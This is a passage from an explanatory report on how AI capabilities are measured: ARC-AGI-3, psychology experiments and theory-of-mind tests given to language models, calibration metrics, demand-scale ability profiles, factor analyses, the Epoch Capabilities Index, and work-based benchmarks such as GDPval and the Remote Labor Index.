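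The scores also measure only part of what Chollet defined as intelligence. His definition accounts for all of a system's experience, while the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the actions within a game. Someone who has played video games for 20 years has an advantage over a beginner, and a leading model may have trained on far more games than that person has played. Outsiders can't tell how many of those games resembled ARC-AGI-3. The private games differ from the public ones, which limits how much practice on similar games could have helped, but the foundation can't rule out such practice for a model as it could for a member of the public.

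OpenAI presented Astra's result as part of its case that AGI had arrived or was close. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reports.

AI systems have now mastered three of the foundation's benchmarks, and each time the foundation has prepared a harder one, which invites the charge of moving the goalposts. The foundation replies that it still defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In its view, each benchmark measures part of the gap that remains, so the tests have to change as AI improves and that gap changes. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, the foundation also said that a perfect score would not prove that AGI exists.

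That answer is consistent, but the foundation has not always been so careful about the reverse inference, from a poor AI score to the absence of AGI. When it published its human results in the spring, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." If a large gap between humans and AI on these games was evidence that AGI did not exist, closing the gap must be at least some evidence that AGI is nearer.

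The next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test invention, with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. The first three benchmarks could be defended well against the charge of moving the goalposts, because testing had shown that all or nearly all of their tasks could be solved by at least some ordinary people. If ARC-AGI-4 requires inventions that most adults could not produce either, a low score will no longer show that a system lacks an ability people typically have.

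## Psychology experiments given to people and models

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a model could finish a level with a wrong idea of how the game worked, and its score did not show this. Psychologists have the same problem with people, so they design experiments in which the pattern of mistakes shows how someone reached an answer. In the Stroop task, people name the color of the ink in which a word is printed. They are slower and make more mistakes when the word "red" is printed in blue ink than when the word and ink match. This difference, which an average score across both conditions would hide, suggests that people read the word automatically and that reading interferes with naming the color.

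### Different mistakes

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 psychology experiments to text, gave them to 54 open-weight models, and compared the models' answers with published data from people who had done the original versions.

Conflicting words reduced people's accuracy on the Stroop task from 98 to 93 percent and the models' accuracy from 93 to 56 percent. The models' drop was about seven times as large, but a summary that reported only the direction of the effect could still call them human-like.

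In the 2-back task, the test-taker reads a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. People wrongly reported a match for 7 percent of ordinary non-matching letters, and models for 33 percent. Forgetting can't explain the models' errors, because all the earlier letters stayed in view, but some models may have misunderstood the task. Only the three models that reasoned before answering were better than people at telling true matches from letters that had appeared earlier but not two places back.

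In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters (adjustable connections), the extra Stroop interference fell to about 4 percentage points, but the excess of false matches was still 35 points. None of these nine reasoned before answering. Hou and colleagues also did not test any closed commercial models, so their results describe small and medium-sized open models better than the leading systems of December 2026.

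### Agreement with people's judgments

Many psychology experiments ask questions that have no correct answer, such as how much blame each of two people deserves for an accident. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common format and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Most of the experiments are about everyday reasoning.

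The main measure is R², the square of the correlation between the average human answer to each question and the average of ten answers from the model. It measures whether the two sets of answers follow the same pattern, so a model can score well with quite different numbers. For example, if people on average assign 20, 40, 60 and 80 points of blame to four drivers and a model assigns 50, 55, 60 and 65, R² is a perfect 1, because the model's ratings rise by 5 points for every 20-point rise in the human ones.

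Even a perfect model of human judgment would fall short of 1, because a different group of participants would have given slightly different averages. Split-half reliability estimates how large this effect is. Researchers divide the participants at random into two halves and correlate the halves' average answers. Since half a sample gives a noisier average than the whole, they then apply a correction:

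r(full) = 2 × r(half) / (1 + r(half))

If the halves correlate at 0.90, the estimate for the full sample is about 0.95.

| Type of experiment | Best model's R² | Human reliability (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Noisy data probably doesn't explain the gap. When 521 new participants repeated 15 of the experiments, their averages matched the original averages with a mean R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini could name the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments, but whether it could name the paper was not significantly related to how closely its answers matched people's.

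The human figures set a demanding standard because they compare one group's average with another's, and a single person would usually agree less well with the average. A model's repeated answers vary little, so ten runs of one model are more like one person answering ten times than like ten people. An R² of 0.59 therefore doesn't show that the model's judgments are more unusual than a typical person's.

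### The same score by a different process

In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) studied how people and AI agents behave during a task. They gave 30 short browser tasks to 97 people and recorded 50 runs each by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's on 13 of the tasks.

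For each task, the researchers trained a program to tell people from agents. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random agent run as more machine-like than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the 13 matched tasks, the programs averaged an AUC of 0.55 when they used only scores and 0.88 when they used details of the behavior. For example, in picture puzzles like those websites use to block bots, agents and people chose the right squares equally often but clicked them in different orders.

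Some of this difference may come from the equipment. People used a screen and mouse, while agents received screenshots and returned commands for other software to carry out. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company with a commercial interest in distinguishing people from machines.

Models can also imitate how people work through a task. In three of the tasks, the classifier mistook current commercial agents for people in at most 20 percent of sessions. For Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained on more than 10 million human choices, the figure was 44 percent. Training models directly on the details that distinguish them from people raised the average to 66 percent, but the average fell to 20 percent when those models did a different task. Matching human behavior in such detail is therefore weak evidence that a model thinks like a person.

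### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. The classic test is the false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble has moved.

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave GPT-4 newly written false-belief tasks, and it solved 75 percent, about as many as six-year-old children (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*). Tomer Ullman had already found that small changes to such tasks could make an earlier model, GPT-3.5, fail. In one standard story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", which misleads a character who can't see inside. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes Ullman's version,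 in which the bag is transparent and the character can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often still attributed the false belief to the character. To critics, such failures suggest that the model recognizes a familiar story and supplies its usual ending.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories with similar changes for GPT-5, Claude and two other reasoning models. The models passed most of them, but all four scored zero on a version in which Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to a suitcase while its owner, Adu, is at school. The flower is in plain view, so Adu should see it when he returns. Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

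This looks like the shortcut that critics describe, but only two questions were of this type, and a reasonable reader might also expect Adu to go to the chest first. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) point out in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* that adults sometimes fail altered versions too.

Some tests use games instead of the familiar stories. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two players try to pick the same word from a list without communicating. For example, one player might be a chef and the other a gardener, and the words might be "saucepan", "rake", "herbs" and "music".

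- If each knows the other's job, both should pick "herbs", which suits both of them.
- If only the chef knows the other's job, both should pick "rake". The gardener has no reason to think of saucepans, and the chef can work that out.
- If neither knows, both should pick "music", the only word unrelated to either job.

Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated as expected nearly every time in the first two conditions. It did poorly in the third unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. Most of the smaller models also did poorly in the second condition, often because they treated their own information as shared.

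*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a player can give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, the goal might be to make Liam think that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 percent of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants. Its results varied more between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, than the participants' results did.

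Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used strategy games in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. In one, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The researchers fitted several mathematical models of decision-making to the players' choices. In the model that best fitted the human players, people predict the opponent's next move and also consider how the opponent will react to their own move. GPT-5 earned about as much as people in this game. It did better than people in a version of rock-paper-scissors, where it adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to match its opponent's sophistication.

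Explaining behavior may be harder for models than predicting it. *CoMMET* (2026) reports that models scored nearly perfectly on simple theory-of-mind tasks but significantly worse when they had to explain why a character acted as they did.

Sahin and colleagues studied how models solve these tasks, mainly using the open-weight Qwen2.5-14B. They ran the model on two versions of a story, copied one internal component's output from the first run into the second, and measured how much the answer shifted. One group of components detected that a belief no longer matched the world, and a later group retrieved the answer.

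The model used mostly the same components when the story involved a photograph taken before the scene changed, or a variable in computer code that kept an old value. Signals from the photograph stories could change the model's answers about beliefs, by slightly more than signals from the belief stories. A memorized script about Sally and Anne would not help much with computer code, so the overlap is evidence against the simplest version of the shortcut theory. The mechanism also seems to differ from the human one, because in people a part of the brain behind the right ear responds much more strongly to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model has additional components specifically for beliefs.

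### Metacognition and calibration

Metacognition, one of Google DeepMind's ten faculties, includes knowing how likely one's own answers are to be right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two parts of this, calibration and sensitivity. Calibration is whether confidence matches accuracy. If it does, answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Sensitivity is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

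A model can have either without the other. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A states 70 percent confidence every time. Model B states 99 percent for its 70 right answers and 90 percent for its 30 wrong ones. The expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

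Model A: 1.0 × |0.70 − 0.70| = 0

Model B: 0.7 × |1 − 0.99| + 0.3 × |0 − 0.90| ≈ 0.28

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its confidence which answers to trust. Model B is badly overconfident, but a user who accepted only answers with at least 95 percent confidence would never accept a wrong one. AUC here is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. It is 0.5 for A and 1 for B.

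In the experiments by Hou and colleagues, models were more overconfident than people. They answered 66 percent of two-choice questions correctly with an average confidence of 86 percent, while people answered 72 percent correctly with an average confidence of 79 percent. The AUC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.57 for models and 0.71 for people. But the probabilities that the models assigned internally to the two answers gave an AUC of 0.76 in the 41 models for which the researchers could calculate it reliably, so the models' stated confidence left out much of the information in those probabilities.

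The bets were no more informative, since 37 of the 54 models always made the same one. One of these models always bet low, even though it was right 87 percent of the time. A rerun with different labels suggested that many models were choosing based on the label rather than the stakes.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, post-training with human feedback made GPT-4's stated confidence match its accuracy less closely, possibly because the system that scored its answers gave higher scores to confident ones.

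In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence to decide when not to answer. They recorded four models' confidence on 1,000 factual questions, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention far better than the other factors they examined, such as how easily relevant information could be found. When they added a pattern of internal activity typical of high confidence to one model, Gemma 3 27B, it abstained less, and adding the opposite pattern made it abstain more. They left a fifth model out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions.

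Moran and Whiting (2026) are more skeptical in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They asked 20 models whether they could answer various questions before trying. After adjusting for differences in overall accuracy, they found that a model that said yes to a question was hardly more likely to do better on it than a model that said no. A model's assessment of itself described other models about equally well. Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because reasoning models worked through the problem before saying whether they could solve it.

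The two findings are compatible, because a model may use its confidence to decide whether to answer even if that confidence mostly reflects how hard the question is for language models in general. Such confidence is still useful, because the model should decline hard questions, but it is less useful for choosing which of several models to trust. Newer models still don't reliably decline when they should, as GPT-6.2 Astra's high hallucination rate shows.

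### Whether a different route counts

Construct validity is especially hard to establish for these results because people disagree about what theory of mind is. Hu and colleagues note that "having theory of mind" can mean giving the same answers as people, or also reaching those answers by the same computation. Most evidence for theory of mind in models concerns the answers, and most evidence against it concerns the computation, so the two can both be correct.

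The mirror test illustrates the case for requiring the same computation. In this test, an animal shows that it recognizes its reflection by touching a mark on its own forehead. A robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass without recognizing itself. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* uses the term "ascription fallacy" for assuming that a machine has the competence behind a human result merely because it produces the same result. It compares such machines to airplanes, which don't explain how birds fly because they fly by a different mechanism.

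Airplanes do fly, so the comparison is a poor argument against saying that language models have an ability, though it is a good argument against using them to explain the human mind. The robot is different because its method can do so little. Further tests would reveal this, since the method would fail as soon as the dot was blue or on the robot's arm. The components that Sahin and colleagues found work for beliefs, photographs and code, so they are much less like the robot's rule.

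A requirement that models perform the same computation as people is also hard to apply when psychologists disagree about what that computation is. For example, some think that people understand each other by reasoning from a theory of how minds work, while others think that people imagine themselves in the other person's place. People may also use several methods to reach the same answer. Someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 usually remembers it instead of working it out, but few would deny that this person can multiply.

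Using a different method from people still matters because a model may then fail in different cases, as the flower story suggests. Evaluators should therefore test more variations of a task before concluding that a model has an ability, but they need not conclude that it lacks the ability just because its method is unusual.

Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. Hu and colleagues warn that difficult variations can test general reasoning more than theory of mind, and de Haan and colleagues suspect that their models failed the flower story because the models could not picture the room. A later success may also be uninformative if the training data included the published failures.

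### Whether human errors are worth copying

Some of the models' differences from people are improvements. In one of Hou and colleagues' tasks, the test-taker presses a key for one color and holds back for another. People wrongly pressed the key on 21 percent of the trials that called for holding back, and the nine largest models never did. A measure of human-likeness would count this against the models, but adding the errors would not make them more capable. The models' extra Stroop errors and false matches are defects because the answers are wrong, whether or not people make the same mistakes.

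In the 11 CogGym experiments for which the original papers reported accuracy, Wu and colleagues found no sign that models match people poorly because they reason better. People averaged 79 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini also matched people's answers more closely in the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs.

That argument doesn't cover questions about blame or fairness, which have no answer key. Judging an accident differently from most people doesn't mean that a person or a model lacks moral reasoning. But an assistant that can't predict how most people will judge an accident may give its user bad advice. Predicting other people's verdicts is a separate ability from giving one's own, and R² mainly measures how closely the model's own verdicts match the average.

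Wu and colleagues came closer to testing prediction by having models state how answers would be distributed across the options. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the best result for text was 0.10, while two halves of the human sample differed by 0.05. For video, the figures were 0.25 and 0.07. The larger gap for video may reflect trouble following moving scenes as much as trouble understanding people.

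## Rating what each task demands, and whether models have a general factor

Varying a test can show that a model's success depends on the question, but to predict which questions it will fail next, evaluators need to know what each question demands. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) give the example of a high jumper. A coach can predict her next jump better from knowing that she can clear two meters than from knowing that she has cleared 85 percent of her attempts, because the percentage depends on how high the bar was.

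In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) measure how demanding each question is by rating it on a set of demand scales. They then find the level on each scale at which a model gets half the questions right, and collect these levels into an ability profile. *Nature* published a revised version under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

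### The demand scales

A written rubric describes the levels of each of the 18 scales, from 0, for a question that does not need the ability, to 5 or more. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a study from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives examples from the spatial scale. Copying text from one document to another is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a mild wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5. On the academic knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, college and graduate study.

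The numbers in parentheses are the ratings of one question, about a 58-year-old medical patient.

| Type | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | attention and search (2), verbal comprehension (3), verbal expression (1), learning and abstraction (0), identifying relevant information (2), critical thinking (2), knowing what one knows (1), understanding other minds (0), logical reasoning (3), quantitative reasoning (2), spatial reasoning (0) |
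| Knowledge | applied sciences, including medicine (5), everyday life (0), formal sciences (2), natural sciences (4), social sciences (0) |
| Other sources of difficulty | atypicality (3), volume (2) |

Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in textbooks or online, which helps to account for contamination. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to answer it. Ten simple additions take longer than one and leave more room for error, but they need no more mathematical ability. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75 percent for a question with four choices.

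OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of the questions, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people.

It is less clear what the levels mean for people. Zhou and colleagues define them by group size, so that in a group of 1,000 people there is a 95 percent chance that at least one can do a level 3 task. This implies that about 3 people in 1,000 can do it (1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003). But the rubrics describe level 3 knowledge as what people typically learn in high school, which far more people have. The scales are therefore better for ranking questions by difficulty than for comparing models with people. Romero and colleagues try to address this with estimates for the whole world population.

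### From ratings to a predicted probability

Zhou and colleagues gave the questions to 15 models. To find a model's ability on one scale, they:

1. Select the questions on which no other demand is higher than this one.
2. Calculate the share that the model gets right at each level.
3. Fit a curve that falls as the demand rises.
4. Find the level at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has the form

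P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where d is the demand, a is the model's ability and k sets how steeply the curve falls.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B answered 62 percent of 3,785 natural science questions correctly, and its ability score was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower its overall accuracy to below 40 percent, but wouldn't change its success rate at each level or its ability score.

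For a rough prediction of this model's success on the medical question, we can use the question's highest demand, which is applied science at level 5. Suppose that the model's ability in applied science is also 4.3 and that k is 1. Then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − 4.3)) ≈ 0.33

If the highest demand were instead level 4, with the same ability, the chance would be about 57 percent.

This calculation uses only one rating. Zhou and colleagues made their own predictions with a random forest trained on all 19 numbers. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts questions by a series of thresholds, such as whether the applied science demand is above 3. The researchers compared it with two programs that used the text of the question. One used word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers, and the other was a small language model they had trained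 for the purpose. The table gives each program's AUC for distinguishing the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings are most useful for unfamiliar benchmarks, where word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. But on those benchmarks, the ratings predicted the performance of OpenAI's o1, the strongest model tested, less well than that of GPT-4o (an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.83). Zhou and colleagues think one reason is a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models. That shortage would be a bigger problem with the models of December 2026.

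Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 percent accuracy. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88, which is a different measure from accuracy and was calculated on familiar tasks.

### What the profiles show

In the 15 profiles, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models did better at logic, mathematics and understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions tested the last ability. The ratings also help explain why researchers disagree about whether models can reason. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90 percent on one reasoning test and below 15 percent on a more demanding one.

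Good predictions do not prove that a model's abilities are divided along these 18 lines. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the 19 numbers predicted success almost as well as the full set. Even atypicality, volume and unguessability alone did fairly well, though none of them is a cognitive ability.

The method can also make a jagged model look smoother than it is. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of a question that demands level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science. A model with an ability of 6 in formal science and 1 in natural science will probably fail it because its natural science is too weak. But the failure counts against its formal science, and the question isn't included in the natural science curve.

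The same study follows 21 models over time and finds steady progress on every scale. It also estimates a profile for a good student aged 13 or 14, using 183 questions from TIMSS, an international school test. The study assumes this student gets a question right if at least 20 percent of real students did. Models overtook the student in 2023 and 2024 in all the areas the study could compare. The best models have since passed level 5 on every scale, but no question has a rating above 5, so their scores depend on how reliably they answer questions that are easy for them. The study had no results for Anthropic's Claude models.

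### Matching models to workplace tasks

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues used ability profiles to judge which workplace tasks suit AI. Two language models rated 19,535 benchmark questions on a new list of 18 abilities that matter in most jobs. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed. They merged the other 16 into eight, because questions that required one ability often required certain others.

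Their formula considers all of a question's demands together. For each ability that the question needs, the margin m is the model's ability minus the demand. The formula combines the margins into

z = α − ln(average of e^(−m))

and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where α is a constant. Suppose that α is 0 and a question needs two abilities, with margins of 2 and −1. A plain average of the margins would give a 62 percent chance of success, but this formula gives 41 percent because the weaker ability counts for more.

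The researchers tested six models from Google and OpenAI. On average, the models were strongest in factual knowledge (5.6), followed by social cognition and language. They were weakest in planning (2.0), reasoning about how to use objects (1.2) and keeping track of objects that are out of view (0.3). These comparisons are rough, because level 4 on one scale may not be as hard as level 4 on another.

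To find out what jobs require, the researchers surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of work, such as logistics and customer service. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, then designed a "robot helper" for each activity by choosing five abilities and dividing 100 points among them.

A model's suitability for an activity is the average of its abilities, weighted by these points. Suppose that employees gave 50 points to factual knowledge, 30 to language and 20 to planning. With the average abilities of the six models, the result would be

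0.5 × 5.6 + 0.3 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 4.4

If employees instead gave 50 points to planning and 20 to factual knowledge, it would be 3.3.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable of the six models for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash came second. The ranking changed little between activities because employees valued much the same abilities in each, especially planning, knowledge, working memory and language. Research, administration and data analysis came out as the best places to use AI when the researchers also considered how important each activity was.

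A basic limitation of the study, which Prunty and colleagues acknowledge, is that employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work required. Planning is important for both an office lunch and a product launch, but a model might be able to plan only the lunch. The scores can therefore help a company decide what to try first, but they do not give a probability of success.

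Employees may also have overlooked abilities they use without noticing, such as keeping track of objects, which few of them chose. The models had no tools, and most questions were text. The researchers checked their method on 20 simulated models whose answers followed the same formula, which shows that the calculation works but not that real models' abilities combine in this way. They did not test the six models on the employees' actual work. The consulting company Accenture supported the research.

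### How many factors explain the scores

Prunty and colleagues had to merge abilities because so many questions require several at once. This overlap also makes it hard to tell how many separate abilities models have, or whether they have a general factor like Spearman's g.

Studies have found different numbers of factors underlying AI models' scores. *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*, by the ADeLe Team, the group behind the demand scales, compares three of these studies. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues used factor analysis and found three factors, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. David Ilić used factor analysis the same year and found only one. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI used a similar method, principal component analysis, and found two components, which he called general capability and "claudiness", after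 Anthropic's Claude models.

The ADeLe Team attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the models and to benchmarks that cover too few abilities. Factor analysis detects only differences between test-takers. If every model in the sample reads English well, reading will not appear as a factor, and neither will an ability that every model lacks.

The share of variance that the first factor explains also depends on the sample. Suppose that a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of two parts, one that depends on how large the model is and how much training it had, and one that is specific to the benchmark. Let the first part have variance V across the models and the second have variance 1. Any two benchmarks then correlate at

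r = V / (V + 1)

and with ten benchmarks, the first component explains (1 + 9r)/10 of the variance.

| Sample of models | V | Correlation | Share explained by first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| From very small to very large | 9 | 0.9 | 91% |
| All of similar size and training | 0.25 | 0.2 | 28% |

The abilities work the same way in both samples, so a high share of variance is weak evidence that a single ability underlies the scores, and little can be learned by comparing it with the 40 to 60 percent typical of human test batteries.

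The same effect appears in a group of children aged 5 to 15, where vocabulary correlates with running speed because older children tend to do better at both. Size and training may affect models' scores in the way age affects children's. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Ruan and colleagues in which the factors behind benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of the computing power used in training.

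Models can have a strong general factor and still have uneven abilities, because factors describe differences between models, while a jagged profile describes differences within one. If three models score 30, 50 and 70 on text and 10, 30 and 50 on images, one factor explains all the differences between them, yet each is 20 points worse at images. So models can have only one to three underlying abilities and also have jagged profiles, though the ADeLe Team thinks these claims are inconsistent. The six models in the workplace study also had uneven abilities, which varied more within each model than between models.

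### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor explains most of the differences between models, a single number can rank them fairly well. Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory to put many benchmarks on one scale. In a standard version of the theory, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

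score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b(C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and a_b is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

This lets us compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model X scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark, model Y scores 50 percent on a hard one, and a_b is 1 for both benchmarks. A third model, Z, scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark and 50 percent on the hard one. Since 1/(1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.88, Z is 2 units more capable than X. Y and Z got the same score on the hard benchmark, so Y is also 2 units above X.

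The published index puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At the faster rate, a year's progress is about 70 percent of the gap between those two models.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
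| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Progress did not slow in the first half of 2026. The rise from GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5 was about 15 points a year. The 90 percent confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so its lead over GPT-5.5 Pro could easily be due to chance.

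An ECI score doesn't correspond to a fixed set of things a model can do, and every score can change when Epoch AI adds models or benchmarks. But an ability profile from Zhou and colleagues depends only on the model's own answers.

The index is also a poor measure of breadth. Two models with the same score may have different strengths, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 do in mathematics and software engineering. An ability that none of the benchmarks test cannot affect the index.

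A weakness that all models share is even easier to miss. If every model is bad at counting objects in pictures, the formula treats counting as a difficult benchmark, though most people find it easy. The index can then keep rising as models improve in other areas, even if they still count worse than people.

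## Paid work: tasks sampled from occupations

Prunty and colleagues estimated how well AI models would suit various jobs without having them do the work. Other researchers collect tasks from many occupations, give them to AI systems and have people judge the results. They measure a system's breadth by the range of jobs it can do, regardless of which mental abilities it uses.

OpenAI's charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't depend on a theory of the mind, and it addresses whether AI can do people's jobs, which many people want to know. It also compares AI with skilled workers instead of ordinary adults.

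The word "most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and the definition leaves open whether physical work counts. A system that could do every office job but couldn't repair a pipe might count as AGI under one reading but not another.

The set of valuable jobs also changes as machines take some of them over. Companies once employed people to do arithmetic all day. When calculators replaced those workers, they could retrain for work that calculators could not do. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) expect AI to be different, because a system that could do all of today's remote work would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs too. This is plausible for a single system that learned all those jobs, but less so for a collection of thousands of programs each built for one job, which could do just as well on a test made from today's work.

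### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval takes its name from gross domestic product (GDP). Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, chose its tasks in three steps:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP.
2. In each sector, they selected the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation qualified if GPT-4o classified at least 60 percent of its tasks as digital, with more weight on important and frequent tasks.
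3. For each of the resulting 44 occupations, experienced professionals wrote 30 tasks based on their own work.

In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quote that meets World Health Organization standards. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

Another professional from the same occupation grades a model by comparing its work with a human expert's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour. Graders agreed only 71 percent of the time, and they could sometimes guess which work came from AI, for example because Grok occasionally included its own name.

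In the original 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6 percent of its work at least as good as the expert's. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 percent by February 2026. Graders preferred its work in 60 percent of comparisons and called 14 percent a tie.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model would save. Suppose that an expert has the model try a task, checks the result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

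T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R is the time needed to check its work, w is the chance that the work is good enough, and H is the time the expert would need alone. H averaged 404 minutes and R 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4 minutes and had a win rate of 39 percent, so

T = 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 359 minutes

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it made the expert only about 1.12 times as fast. The expert would have needed about 464 minutes with GPT-4o, which won 12.5 percent of comparisons, and that is longer than working without help. The expert would need about 275 minutes at GPT-5.2 Pro's win rate of 60 percent if the other times stayed the same.

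### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from 240 complete projects instead of tasks written for a test. Most came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork who sold the researchers copies of past work. One project is to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another is to arrange the song "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. The projects took people 29 hours on average, but half the projects took less than 12.

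For each project, three evaluators read the client's brief, compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and vote on whether the AI's work passes. It passes if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's does and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5 percent of the projects, or six. It would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Many failures were basic. Agents submitted files that wouldn't open, a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, and pictures of a house whose appearance changed between views.

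Scores have since risen quickly. The table combines figures from Mazeika and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Scale Labs.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |

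GPT-6 Astra was second in October with 20.8 percent. With 240 projects, that is a difference of one project.

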